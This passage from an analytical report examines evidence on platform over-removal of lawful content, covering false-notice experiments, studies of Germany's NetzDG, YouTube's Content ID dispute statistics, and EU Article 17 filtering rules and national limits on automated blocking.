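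Three providers left the page up, but only XS4ALL showed that it had read the page. UPC distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for evidence that the society existed. Freeler never dealt with the complaint, so it might also have left an unlawful page online. Counting every refusal as a careful decision would therefore overstate how carefully the providers reviewed the complaint.

The test shows that a false complaint could get a lawful page removed, because nothing else would have caused these removals. It does not show whether providers acted out of fear of liability or unwillingness to spend time checking, since Nas sent no well-founded complaints for comparison and none to providers free of liability. The invented customer also never answered the providers' messages, so the providers had to decide alone. Nas expected most real customers to reply or take the page down themselves.

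Ten companies are also a small sample. Even if Nas had drawn them at random from a large population, seven in ten would fit a true compliance rate from about 35% to 93%.

### Seven Indian companies

India's rules of April 2011 gave online services 36 hours to disable prohibited material after a complaint from an "affected person". Prohibited material included content that was "disparaging" or related to gambling, but the rules defined neither term. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent companies, whose names he withheld.

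| Company | What the notice attacked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A, search engine | Three websites found by searching for "online gambling" | Denied that the rules applied to it, but removed every page of all three sites |
| B, news site | One reader's comment on the campaign for a new state of Telangana | Removed all 15 comments under the article |
| C, news site | A reader's comment in favour of legal gambling, and the site's own article | Removed that comment and seven others, but kept the article |
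| D, web portal | The same three websites | Rejected the notice, but the links disappeared |
| E, search engine | The same three websites | Its Indian office denied responsibility, but the links disappeared after seven days |
| F, shopping site | Nappies that allegedly "harm minors" by causing rashes | Rejected the notice as frivolous and threatened legal action |
| G, news site | Two readers' comments on Telangana, one of them Dara's own | Removed both without explanation |

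Dara counts six of the seven as having complied too readily, but that figure is uncertain. Company D may have bought its search results from company E, in which case the links disappeared because of E's decision and the count is five of six. Two of the three gambling sites did offer gambling, so parts of them may have been unlawful. The rules are also so vague that a comment in favour of legal gambling arguably did "relate to gambling", whereas Multatuli's text was clearly lawful.

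The most useful evidence is that the companies removed material they had not been asked to remove. B deleted 14 comments that the notice had not mentioned, and C deleted seven. A took down whole websites, including sections on games of skill such as chess, although the notice had identified no particular page. A company that had weighed the complaint would have had little reason to remove so much. A replied that the law did not apply but complied anyway, which fits the theory that a provider removes material when the legal risk is uncertain and it loses almost nothing by removing the material.

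Commercial interest also seems to have mattered. C defended its own article but not its readers' comments, and F, which had a product to sell, hired a law firm to answer. This matches the prediction that a service removes less when it loses more by removing. But the notices differed too, which may also explain the responses. The complaint about nappies was the silliest of the seven, and the rules did not cover a site's own articles, so Dara himself later considered that part of the test a mistake.

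India's Supreme Court later narrowed the duty that Dara had tested. According to a summary by the law firm IndiaLaw, the court held in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) that a service must act only on a court order or a government notification, not on a private complaint alone. Sending the same notices to the same companies after that ruling would have shown how much of their compliance came from the law.

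### Later tests, and tests in reverse

Few researchers have tested real providers by sending them false complaints. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) keeps a list of studies of wrongful removal, and only the tests involving Mill, Multatuli and the Indian companies used this method. The list's compiler, who used to work on removals at Google, notes that many of the studies come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression. Bits of Freedom campaigns for free expression, and Dara held a fellowship named after Google, a company with an interest in lighter liability. These interests may have affected which complaints the researchers chose to send, though they don't change what the providers did.

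All three tests measured how employees handled complaints. A filter applies one threshold to every upload without waiting for a complaint, so a company's caution takes effect when engineers set that threshold. Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Black Box Tinkering*, came closer to testing this by uploading specially made content and tracking it through filtering, complaint, removal and notice to the user. Fiala and Husovec cite this study, along with those of Nas and Dara, as evidence that providers comply too readily with false notices.

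Under the DSA, researchers have mostly run the test in reverse, by reporting content they believed to be illegal and counting how much platforms removed. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that YouTube removed only around a third of what was reported. In a test by the monitoring group DigiQ in Slovakia, Facebook removed 6.1% of the illegal hate speech reported to it and Instagram removed 12.1%. The Latvian think tank Providus ran a similar experiment in the Baltic states, and Re:Baltica's *No Violations Found* reports that platforms often treated users' complaints as a formality and responded almost exclusively to regulators.

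These results count against the idea that platforms remove whatever anyone complains about. They fit the threshold formula better, because a platform that ignores one user's report under the DSA runs little risk of a fine. The platforms may also have disagreed with the researchers about what was illegal, and companies of this size handle complaints differently from a Dutch hosting firm in 2004. Low removal rates for reported posts do not show that the same platforms' filters leave lawful posts up. A researcher could measure both wrongful removals and failures to remove illegal posts by mixing well-founded and baseless complaints in the same batch, but no published test under the DSA appears to have done so.

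## Germany's NetzDG: what happened to lawful comments

Networks' half-yearly NetzDG reports for 2018 gave the first evidence of how companies behaved under the threat of the law's fines. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, compared the reports from the three biggest networks.

| Network | Complaints, January–June 2018 | Complaints, July–December 2018 | Staff for NetzDG complaints |
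|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 | over 50 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 | about 100 |
| Facebook | 886 | 500 | about 65 |

The networks answered most complaints within 24 hours, and Twitter rejected about nine in ten. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) reports that users sent Twitter nearly half a million complaints in 2018 and that it removed at least 50,000 tweets. Facebook and YouTube had slightly higher rates in the first half of 2023, removing or blocking content after 13.1% and 16.0% of complaints respectively, according to *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (The Future of Free Speech, 2024).

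Facebook had the most users but by far the fewest complaints, which Heldt traces to the design of its complaint form. Twitter and YouTube put a NetzDG option in the ordinary menu for reporting a post. Facebook's menu offered only categories from its own rules, such as nudity or harassment. To complain under NetzDG, a user had to find a separate link beside the company's legal notice, and the form then warned that false statements could be punishable. Facebook's 65 specialists averaged fewer than 14 complaints each in six months, while Twitter's team averaged roughly 5,000 per person.

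By the first half of 2023, the number of complaints Facebook counted had risen to 124,597, about 140 times the figure for the same months of 2018. Unlawful speech can hardly have grown that much, so the number of complaints probably depended more on how easy it was to complain than on what people posted.

According to *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021), the German authorities fined Facebook five million euros for an erroneous compliance report. Facebook's complaint form was hidden, and because few users found it, many complaints were missing from the published count. As of September 2021, the Facebook fine was the only legally effective one under the act, so in almost four years no network had paid a final fine for leaving unlawful posts up. The expected penalty for missing one post was probably far lower than the 50-million-euro maximum suggests, although the networks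 could not have known that in 2018.

### What a high rejection rate can prove

Heldt concluded that the takedown figures showed no sign of the widespread over-removal that some had feared, and that the reports contained too little information to be a basis for judging or revising the law.

The removal rates rule out the crudest prediction about NetzDG, that networks would delete whatever anyone reported, because the rates would then be near 100%. But they don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful. If a network receives 1,000 complaints and removes 100 posts, the rate is 10% whether all 100 posts were unlawful or only 10 were. The rate also depends on who complains. If many users report political opinions they merely dislike, a network that removes every post with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful will still reject most complaints.

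The complaint figures also omit much of what the networks deleted, because they exclude posts that users reported through the ordinary menu and posts that a filter caught before anyone complained. YouTube stated in its report that it already filtered every uploaded video for unlawful content and presented this as an additional way of complying with NetzDG, although the law required action only after a complaint. In the same report, YouTube conceded that algorithms cannot distinguish terrorist propaganda from critical coverage of terrorist groups, or incitement from political satire.

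The official evaluation had the same gap. A parliamentary paper by the FDP-Fraktion (2021), the liberal Free Democrats' group in the Bundestag, quotes the justice ministry's evaluation as calling systematic over-removal "bloße Spekulation" (mere speculation) in the absence of a full review of content. The government went further in its own report and found no signs of over-removal, but this was partly because it had not examined the deleted posts. As Andres and Slivko note, the report also acknowledged that the data were not sufficient to evaluate the quality of the networks' decisions.

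In March 2021, Liesching, Funke and colleagues published *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, a partial evaluation that took a more critical approach. They defined what would count as evidence of over-removal and applied those criteria to earlier studies, monitoring reports and the networks' own figures. The FDP parliamentary group contrasted their study with the government's finding because the ministry's evaluation had used no such criteria. Clear criteria are an improvement, but these existing sources cannot show how many deleted posts were lawful.

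### Comments that disappeared in 2023

The Future of Free Speech collected some of the missing evidence by copying comments before they disappeared. It selected ten large Facebook pages and ten large YouTube channels in each of Germany, France and Sweden, all belonging to national media or politicians. The German accounts included those of the newspaper Bild and Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). For two weeks in each country, in June and July 2023, software fetched the comments under recent posts every eight to ten minutes and recorded which ones later disappeared.

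Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4%) disappeared. Lawyers then judged a random sample of 1,000 deleted comments from each platform in Germany and France, and all the deleted comments in Sweden. The timing helps the comparison because the DSA did not apply to the largest platforms until late August of that year. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Platform and country | Comments deleted | Lawful share of deletions | Lawful deletions as a share of all comments |
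|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.58% |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.10% |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.44% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.3% |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.9% |

More than 80% of the deleted German comments expressed ordinary opinions without attacking anyone. One such comment denied that there was a climate crisis. The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG may have made platforms overcautious, but acknowledges that its data cannot establish this.

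The data show that lawful comments disappear in large numbers, but the case that NetzDG caused this is weak. A comment can disappear because its author, the page owner or the platform deleted it, and the software could not distinguish these cases. To argue that the platforms were mostly responsible, the study cites Meta's statement that it found 88.8% to 94.8% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. Those percentages cover only Meta's own actions, so they do not measure how many comments authors or page owners deleted.

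The lawyers also judged the comments only against criminal law, not against Facebook's and YouTube's rules, so the study cannot show how many deletions were mistakes by the platforms' own standards. Page owners may apply their own rules, but only two of the twenty German pages and channels had published any.

Even the legal judgement was sometimes difficult, because the lawyers could not see what a deleted reply was responding to. One of the study's examples of an unlawful German comment begins "Give him a medal", which is recognisable as an offence only to someone who knows what video it was posted under.

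Lawful comments also commonly make up a very high share of deleted comments where there is no law like NetzDG. In Sweden, which had no such law, the share was 94.6% on both platforms. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook, cited by The Future of Free Speech, found that 98.9% of deleted comments were lawful, the same figure as for YouTube in Germany. The share also falls when people post more unlawful comments, even if the platform treats lawful ones no differently. The two weeks studied in France overlapped with riots over the police killing of a teenager, which may explain part of France's lower figures.

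The last column of the table avoids some of this problem, and its results are mixed. On YouTube, lawful deletions were nearly twice as common in Germany as in France, but on Facebook they were only about half as common. Both companies faced the same German law and the same maximum fine, so NetzDG alone cannot explain the pattern. The choice of channels may explain some of it, since the German YouTube sample included Deutsche Welle, a state-owned broadcaster that often publishes in English for viewers abroad.

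The small number of formal complaints makes a direct effect even less likely. YouTube acted on about 31,000 NetzDG complaints in the first half of 2023, about 2,400 a fortnight across the whole service. The ten German channels in the study lost 23,070 comments in one fortnight. Even if every successful complaint had concerned a comment on those channels, complaints would account for only about a tenth of the deletions. Google reported that automated systems first flagged 99.4% of the comments it removed in the first quarter of 2023. If NetzDG did increase deletions on YouTube, it must have done so mainly by leading the company to tighten its filters or rules, which the study did not examine.

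The Future of Free Speech also concludes that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal. Testing that conclusion would require a sample of the comments that stayed up, but the lawyers judged only deleted ones. About 351,000 comments stayed up on the German Facebook pages. If one in a thousand of them was unlawful, Facebook and the page owners left about 350 unlawful comments online, compared with the six or so unlawful comments that were deleted.

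### Fewer hateful tweets

Two teams of economists estimated the law's effect with difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over the same period when the law affects one more than the other. Andres and Slivko compared followers of the AfD in Germany with followers of a similar party, the FPÖ, in Austria, where NetzDG did not apply. They collected 160,000 tweets about migration and religion that 1,337 users posted from mid-2016 to mid-2019. Perspective, a Google classifier, scored each tweet from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related qualities.

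Average toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.42 in Germany after NetzDG and rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in Austria. The simplest estimate of the law's effect is

(0.42 − 0.45) − (0.43 − 0.40) = −0.06.

The estimate shrank to −0.02 when Andres and Slivko compared each user's tweets with that user's earlier ones and adjusted for month and account age. They found similar falls for insults and severe toxicity, a slightly larger fall for attacks on people's identity (0.03), and no clear change for threats. The number of hateful tweets fell by about 10%, with roughly one fewer identity attack per user each month.

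These results are valid only if, without the law, German tweets would have changed in the same way as Austrian tweets. Half of the raw difference came from Austrian tweets becoming more toxic, and the FPÖ joined the Austrian government in December 2017, just before NetzDG's fines became enforceable. Some of the apparent effect could therefore come from Austrian politics. Andres and Slivko found no effect when they tested a start date one year earlier. This suggests that the two countries' trends did not already differ, but it cannot rule out an influence that arrived at the same time as the law.

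Jiménez Durán and colleagues collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for refugee. They compared users whose earlier tweets had been especially toxic with everyone else, rather than using Austria as a comparison. Relative to the average, the toxicity of the first group's tweets fell by 19%. Part of this fall may be a statistical artefact, because people selected for unusually bad scores tend to score better later regardless of the law. When the researchers compared AfD followers with other users, the fall was about 5%. This figure is more reliable, and it matches Andres and Slivko's figure of 0.02, which is also about 5% of their average toxicity score.

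A lower toxicity score does not mean that fewer tweets broke the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues give the examples of "I don't like refugees", which scores 0.41, and "Refugees are trash", which scores 0.8, but neither score shows whether a German court would convict. Andres and Slivko also found that the change came mainly from moderately hateful tweets, while the number of very hateful ones hardly changed, so much of the affected speech was probably lawful. Some readers will see that as a benefit of the law and others as a harm, depending partly on whether users chose milder words or Twitter deleted harsher tweets.

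Neither Andres and Slivko nor Jiménez Durán and colleagues could see deleted tweets. Andres and Slivko think that most users adapted, and they take the absence of any effect on other topics as a sign that Twitter moderated carefully. But careless moderation would also have mainly affected tweets about migration and religion, where lawful tweets most resemble unlawful ones. Jiménez Durán and colleagues provide better evidence for adaptation, because they found no fall in the number of surviving tweets by highly toxic users. If Twitter had deleted many of these users' lawful tweets, that number should have dropped, unless the users posted more to make up for it.

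### Hate crime and the use of the networks

Jiménez Durán and colleagues then looked for offline effects. Using records of 10,080 attacks and other incidents directed at refugees, they compared German municipalities that had many AfD Facebook followers per head with those that had few. After NetzDG, municipalities with one standard deviation more followers per head had about 1% fewer incidents than they would otherwise have had. The percentage is approximate because most municipalities had no incidents in a typical quarter.

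Places with many AfD voters did not see the same decline once the researchers accounted for Facebook followers, which is evidence against the idea that right-wing areas simply calmed down after the refugee crisis. The effect was about twice as large for incidents with several attackers, although the researchers knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. A household survey found no improvement in social media users' attitudes towards refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues infer that the law made attacks harder to coordinate.

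The timing of the decline leaves some doubt about its cause. It began in the last quarter of 2017, when NetzDG was in force but the networks still had until January to set up their complaint procedures. They may have started early. But Germany also held a federal election that September, which makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to the law, even though the researchers controlled for local election results.

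The researchers also compared Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose hate crime had followed the same course before the law. After 2017, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this mix. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the homicide rate showed no similar break, as expected if the cause was specific to hate. Lithuania makes up 55% of the mix, but the result holds without it. Because the comparison includes only one country with the law, any other German development that affected hate crime after 2017 could have contributed to the difference.

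The number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany rose by about 8% relative to three websites the law didn't cover and to the same services in other countries. Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that most users prefer somewhat stricter moderation. If so, networks would have a commercial reason to delete some lawful posts even without a fine.

The researchers warn against treating their results as a blanket endorsement, because they did not measure the harm to legitimate debate. They cite an expert-opinion index in which Germany fell from third place for freedom of expression in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020, but they cannot say whether NetzDG contributed. Two of them, Müller and Schwarz, concede in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025) that removing posts may distort online speech, and suggest that language models could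 soften hateful wording instead.

### Company rules in place of the law

All three networks in Heldt's study first checked a reported post against their own community guidelines. They checked it against German criminal law only if it passed and the user had complained specifically under NetzDG. They removed a post worldwide if it broke the guidelines, but blocked it only in Germany if it broke only German law. NetzDG permitted this order as long as the networks removed or blocked unlawful posts on time.

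Checking comments against company guidelines before the law saves money. A moderator can apply one set of guidelines in many countries, whereas deciding whether a comment amounts to criminal insult takes legal training and knowledge of the context. If a comment is deleted under the guidelines, nobody has to decide whether it was lawful. This order also protects the company against fines, because guidelines broader than the criminal code catch most unlawful posts, along with many lawful ones.

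This practice predates NetzDG. According to Jiménez Durán and colleagues, YouTube had banned hate speech by 2006, Facebook by 2012 and Twitter by 2015. Heldt thought that networks might widen their guidelines further to cover every country's definition of hate speech, but she did not show that they had. Müller and Schwarz argue that moderation should follow existing law to avoid adding new restrictions on speech. NetzDG took its list of offences from existing law, but the networks still applied their own rules first.

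The best-documented part of NetzDG's record is that the networks applied their own rules before the law, since they described this practice themselves. There is fairly good evidence that the law made tweets slightly less hateful, and suggestive evidence that it reduced violence. None of these studies measured whether it led the networks to delete more lawful posts. To find out, researchers would have needed samples of deleted posts from before and after 2018, with a record of who deleted each one and under which rule.

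## Copyright upload filters: blocked and disputed uploads

Researchers studying deletions under NetzDG had to copy comments before they disappeared. Copyright filtering is better documented because YouTube publishes how many claims its Content ID filter makes, how many of them uploaders dispute and how the disputes end. These figures are good evidence of how a large matching system performs. Content ID is more than a decade older than Article 17, the EU rule that makes platforms liable for infringing uploads they did not try hard enough to keep out, so the figures are weaker evidence of what the law changed.

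### From reference file to appeal

YouTube (2021) described the process in its first copyright transparency report, which covers January to June 2021.

1. A rightholder with access to the system, such as a film studio or record label, gives YouTube a reference file for each work and states which rights it owns in which countries.
2. YouTube computes a fingerprint from the file and compares uploads with it. When the system finds a match, it automatically places a claim on the video.
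3. The rightholder has chosen in advance what should happen to matching videos. It can block them, "monetize" them by taking the advertising revenue, or just track them. The choice can differ from country to country.
4. The uploader can edit out the matched passage or dispute the claim. The rightholder then has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request the video's removal. If it does nothing, the claim expires.
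5. If the rightholder upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. Under the 2021 procedure, the rightholder had another 30 days and had to either release the claim or file a formal removal request under copyright law.
6. An uploader whose video YouTube removes can send a counter-notice. YouTube then restores the video unless the rightholder shows within ten business days that it has gone to court.

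The rightholder decides disputes about its own claims at every step except the last. YouTube says that it cannot know who holds a licence and that it is not a court.

Content ID cannot distinguish lawful quotation or parody from piracy because a fingerprint records only sounds and images. YouTube concedes that matching technology cannot assess "complex legal considerations like fair use or fair dealing", the American and British counterparts of the European exceptions. Makers of filtering software admitted the same limitation during the official consultations on Article 17 (Guzel, 2025, *Between Compliance and Control*).

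A filter can also correctly match an upload to material that the claimant doesn't own. A news channel supplied reference material that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then claimed other channels' videos of the rover, including NASA's own. Because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, YouTube gives few rightholders access to Content ID. In 2025, 7,626 had access and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Those who used it accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site.

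### Claims, disputes and uncontested errors

The table compares YouTube's first report with its latest. The automated share in the right-hand column is for 2024 and comes from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | January–June 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 722,649,569 | 2,502,941,368 |
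| Share made automatically | 99.6% | over 99% |
| Claims disputed | 3,698,019 (0.51%) | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes won by uploaders | over 60% | 67.42% |
| Claims that uploaders defeated | at least 2.2 million | about 8.7 million |
| Defeated claims as a share of all claims | 0.31% | 0.35% |

The minimum number of wrong claims may be somewhat below the 8.7 million that were defeated, because some rightholders probably let valid claims lapse when the video earned too little to be worth a reply. YouTube counts an expired claim as a win for the uploader.

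The disputes that rightholders won are less informative, because the rightholders themselves decided them. In 2025, uploaders who appealed after a rightholder rejected their dispute won 75% of the time. Those who appealed presumably had stronger cases than those who gave up, but a rightholder's first rejection is still weak evidence that its claim was right.

The larger uncertainty is how many of the 99.5% of claims that nobody disputed were wrong. If one in ten uploaders who receive a wrong claim disputes it and wins, the 8.7 million claims defeated in 2025 imply about 87 million wrong claims, or 3.5% of the total. If only one in a hundred does so, about 870 million claims were wrong, or 35%. YouTube's figures are compatible with either rate.

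Few uploaders are likely to dispute a claim. Someone who wasn't making money from a video loses no income when a record label starts collecting its advertising revenue. Persisting can also be risky, because a formal removal can bring a copyright "strike", and YouTube deletes a channel after three, as Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) explain in *Mandate to overblock*. They add that most users comply with claims without appealing, citing Kaye and Gray, who analysed 144 YouTube videos to learn how creators understand copyright law and try to avoid trouble with it.

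Before filters became common, rightholders mostly enforced copyright by sending notices, and research on that procedure suggests the same. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017) examined over 108 million removal requests from a six-month period, most of them to Google's web search. Later writers on Content ID cite it as evidence that only a small fraction of people whose lawful uploads are removed use the complaint procedure. In Fiala and Husovec's laboratory experiment, players also protested less as they gained experience.

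Uploading test videos avoids the problem, because the researcher knows which claims are wrong whether or not anyone disputes them. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers consider the matching technology advanced and blame the errors on how it is used. They attribute the wrongful flags to copyright trolls, who claim works they do not own, and the missed videos largely to YouTube's restrictions on who may use the system.

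The 45% is a false-positive rate, the share of unclaimable videos that Content ID flagged, for music that the researchers selected. It is not the share of Content ID's claims that are wrong. Most claims on YouTube may well concern recent hits whose ownership is clear. But the experiment shows that wrong claims can be common for some kinds of music, and YouTube's statistics would not distinguish them from correct claims unless the uploader disputed them.

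### Blocked videos and diverted revenue

Paul Keller followed the Article 17 negotiations for COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain. In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2021), he calculated that there were 2.2 million unjustified actions and concluded that "overblocking is real". In *Article 17*, published on the same blog in June 2024, he called overblocking "a fairly marginal outcome".

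YouTube's later reports changed Keller's mind. They showed that rightholders monetised more than 90% of claims, so most wrong claims cost the uploader revenue but left the video online. In September 2022, YouTube had also introduced a faster appeal for blocked videos only, and uploaders filed 94,343 of these appeals in the second half of 2023. About 45% failed, which left roughly 50,000 wrongful blocks. Keller divided these wrongful blocks by the 1.02 billion claims made in the same six months to get a "false positive rate" of 0.005%.

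This calculation makes blocking look more accurate than it is, because at least 90% of those claims blocked nothing. If as many as 10% of claims led to a block, the rate would be about 52,000 in 102 million, or 0.05%, ten times Keller's figure. With fewer blocks, the rate would be higher. Keller's figure is also not a false-positive rate in the usual sense, because calculating one would require the number of lawful uploads. It also leaves out everyone who did not use the faster appeal.

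Even so, 0.05% is small, and a lack of complaints is better evidence of a correct decision when a video is blocked than when it is monetised, because an uploader has more reason to complain about losing a video than about losing a few cents of advertising revenue. Keller's conclusion would be badly wrong only if the great majority of wrongly blocked uploaders gave up, which is possible given how rarely users complain elsewhere.

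Keller is also reassured that uploaders dispute automated claims about half as often as manual ones (0.54% against 1.13% in 2024). This comparison is weak evidence on whether software is more accurate than people, because rightholders make manual claims on videos that the software missed. YouTube says that some of those videos use a work only briefly. Brief uses are more likely to be lawful quotation.

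Keller's two verdicts differ less than they seem to. His figure of 2.2 million included diverted revenue, as he said at the time, and in 2024 he still thought disputes over revenue affected users more than blocking did. But he had dropped his prediction that upload filters would take lawful videos offline on a large scale.

EU copyright law has no explicit rules on measures that affect monetisation, according to *Copyright Content Moderation in the EU* (Quintais, Katzenbach and colleagues, 2022). Article 17 forbids platforms from blocking or removing lawful uploads, but this does not obviously help a parodist whose video stays up while a film studio collects the income.

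Article 17 did not produce the mass blocking its critics expected, probably because rightholders were willing to monetise uploads instead. In the threshold model, the provider must either leave an item up and risk a penalty or remove it. Content ID adds a third option, which is to keep the video online and pay the rightholder. This works because copyright owners will accept money, and no comparable arrangement exists for insults or terrorist propaganda.

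Rightholders' option to monetise claimed videos has since narrowed. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* states that YouTube blocks Shorts of one to three minutes with an active claim, whatever the rightholder chose. Since October 2024, YouTube has classed new vertical videos of that length as Shorts. Rightholders again chose to monetise more than 90% of claims in 2025, but that figure now overstates the share of claimed videos that stayed online.

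### YouTube before and after Article 17

Dergacheva and Katzenbach believe they were the first to try to measure the effect of Article 17 on YouTube. They compared Germany, where the new rules took effect on 1 August 2021, with France, which adopted its own on 24 November. They selected 83,676 videos by German and French channels from a sample of four million that other researchers had catalogued in 2019, then checked in 2022 which were still available.

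Of these, 6,311 (7.5%) had become unavailable. YouTube's own labels were little help in finding out why:

| YouTube's explanation | Videos |
|---|---|
| Unknown reason | 3,145 |
| Uploader's privacy settings | 2,774 |
| Deletion of the associated account | 383 |
| Copyright complaint | 8 |
| False advertising | 1 |

The researchers argue that many more than eight of these cases involved copyright. A channel deleted after three copyright strikes appears as an account deletion, and a video its owner takes down after a claim appears under "unknown reason". They therefore counted unexplained removals and account deletions as copyright-related if the video belonged to a category that attracts many copyright claims, such as music, film or entertainment. This raised the total from eight to 1,819, or 2.2% of the sample.

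After excluding private videos, Dergacheva and Katzenbach classed 1,079 of 1,681 German removals (64%) as copyright-related, compared with 735 of 1,855 French removals (40%). A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers say they cannot prove that Article 17 caused it, but they consider Germany's earlier adoption the most plausible explanation. They note that French users visited pirate sites more often, which should have led to more copyright removals in France.

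The evidence for their explanation is weak. For less than four months of the three-year period, Germany had the new rules and France did not, and the researchers did not know when each video had disappeared. They also classified the lost videos mainly by category. If the German channels posted more music and entertainment, a larger share of their lost videos would count as copyright-related even if YouTube treated both countries identically, and the comparison does not adjust for this. Germany's law also gave users much stronger protection against automated blocking than France's. If that protection worked, there should have been fewer removals in Germany.

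The study also reports that German YouTube became less diverse. It measures this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squared percentage shares of each channel category and rises as channels concentrate in fewer categories. Between 2019 and 2022, the index rose by 267 points in Germany (from 958 to 1,225) and by 83 in France. Lifestyle channels grew from 215 of the 1,372 channels in the German sample to 395 of 1,320, which by itself adds about 650 points, more than the whole German rise. YouTube also stopped using four categories, including gaming and sports, so some channels may only have changed labels. Both the growth in lifestyle channels and the change in categories could have happened without copyright enforcement.

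None of this shows how many of the lost videos were lawful. Two older studies that Dergacheva and Katzenbach cite offer slightly more evidence. Gray and Suzor (2020) found that YouTube had removed about 1% of a random sample of 76.7 million videos for apparent copyright violations, while Erickson and Kretschmer (2018) found that 15.5% of a sample of parodies had disappeared. The difference fits the prediction that removals cluster in lawful content that resembles infringement. However, Erickson and Kretschmer counted nearly every missing parody, whatever the reason for its disappearance, and some parodies infringe copyright.

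Better labels have since become available. Under the DSA, YouTube reported more than 946,000 decisions on intellectual property in the 30 days before 27 July 2024, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (2024). That was more than any other very large platform reported. Dergacheva and Katzenbach's findings suggest that this total may be too low.

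### The Court's conditions for lawful filtering

Poland argued that Article 17 forced platforms to filter uploads and gave users too little protection. In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted the first claim. It found that platforms must in practice use automatic tools to check uploads before publication. It also found that this restricts freedom of expression, and that the EU legislature is legally responsible for the restriction because the filtering follows directly from the liability rules.

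The Court nevertheless upheld the article because it considered the restriction justified given six safeguards. Five are provisions of the article itself, such as the protection of lawful uploads and users' right to complain. The other, which matters most in practice, is the Court's reading of the ban on general monitoring, under which nobody can require a platform to block content if recognising it as unlawful would take an independent assessment.

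According to Computer Law Review International's *Court of Justice of the EU* (2022), the Court held that a filter that might not "distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. No matching system can recognise parody, so a strict reading would rule out all of them. The bar on independent assessment offers a way to avoid this result. A platform can automatically block a complete copy of a film, because this requires no judgement about purpose, but it should let a doubtful clip go online and wait for the rightholder to complain.

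In terms of the threshold model, the Court told platforms to block only when they are nearly certain that an upload infringes. It accepted that in some cases only a rightholder's notice can stop an infringement. But the judgment set no penalty for blocking too much, so platforms' financial incentives stayed the same except where national law changed them.

The Commission's guidance had already taken a similar position in June 2021. As Guzel describes it, the guidance limits automatic blocking to "manifestly infringing" uploads, but lets rightholders "earmark" works whose availability could cause them significant harm. Platforms may then block even lawful uses of those works at upload. Guzel objects that the guidance sets no clear limit on which works qualify or how long the blocking may last.

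### National limits on automated blocking

Germany's act on the liability of content-sharing services forbids automatic blocking of uploads that the law presumes to be permitted, and it sets numerical limits that a machine can check. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* lists the conditions for this presumption. The upload must use less than half of the original work and combine it with other content. The use must also be minor, which means non-commercial and under 15 seconds of audio or video, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of graphics.

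A user who exceeds these limits can flag the upload as a permitted use, and the platform must leave it up for the time being. The rules do not protect excerpts from a film or live broadcast until its first public showing has ended. A "trusted" rightholder can also demand immediate removal if an upload is evidently infringing and commercially harmful.

Germany's rule relies on a clip's length because software can measure that but can't judge whether the clip is a quotation. This creates other mistakes, since an infringing 14-second clip gets through, while a lawful 40-second quotation depends on the uploader knowing how to flag it. Platforms also need to match content during upload. Keller noted in 2021 that even YouTube had only gained this ability that March, and he questioned whether the law could fairly require it of smaller services.

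Four other countries also limit blocking. Austria protects "small parts of a work" much as Germany does. Czech law allows automatic blocking only of content "identical or equivalent" to the protected work, a test from the Advocate General's opinion in the Polish case. In Sweden, a platform may block an upload automatically only if it infringes copyright "with a high degree of probability". Bulgaria forbids platforms from blocking anything that does not infringe copyright, which protects more uploads in theory but gives engineers no criterion to build into a filter.

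Some of these laws also penalise platforms for wrongful blocking, as the threshold model implies they should. Austria can fine platforms that block lawful uploads systematically and to a considerable extent. Swedish users can claim damages, and German user associations can seek injunctions. Czech law goes furthest by letting an organisation seek a ban on a service that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads. COMMUNIA calls this disproportionate because it would also silence everyone else on the platform.

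Most member states did much less. COMMUNIA counted 19 that essentially copied the directive's wording. Italy, Spain and Lithuania required disputed uploads to stay offline until the complaint was decided, which COMMUNIA considers contrary to the Court's ruling.

### Whether the limits changed outcomes

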